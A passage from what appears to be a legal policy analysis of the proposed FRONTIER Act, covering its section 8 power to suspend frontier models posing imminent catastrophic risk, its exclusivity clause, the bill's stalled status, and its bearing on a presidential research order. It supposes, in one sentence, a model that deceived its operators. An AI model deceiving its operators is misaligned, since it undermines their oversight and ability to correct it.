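Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. If the only way to fix a model was to find out why it deceived its operators, the developer would have a strong reason to do that research. But the government could not compel the research, and the developer could abandon the model instead.

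These proposals suggest that their sponsors think current law gives the government too little power to test or stop models. They are weaker evidence of what courts would decide, and one clause in the FRONTIER Act suggests that current law may already give the government some of this power. The clause would make section 8 the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and it would forbid reading other laws to allow such restrictions. Obernolte would have had little reason to rule out other laws if he had been sure that none of them allowed these restrictions.

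None of this was close to becoming law in the fall. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bills that Congress does not pass by early January will have to be reintroduced.

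If the FRONTIER Act passed as written, the 20 percent order would be harder to defend in some circumstances. A president who cited an imminent catastrophe to justify the order, and who limited other development to make room for the research, would have to go through section 8. If the worry were about models several years away, the president could still try the DPA but would have a harder time explaining why the matter couldn't wait for Congress.
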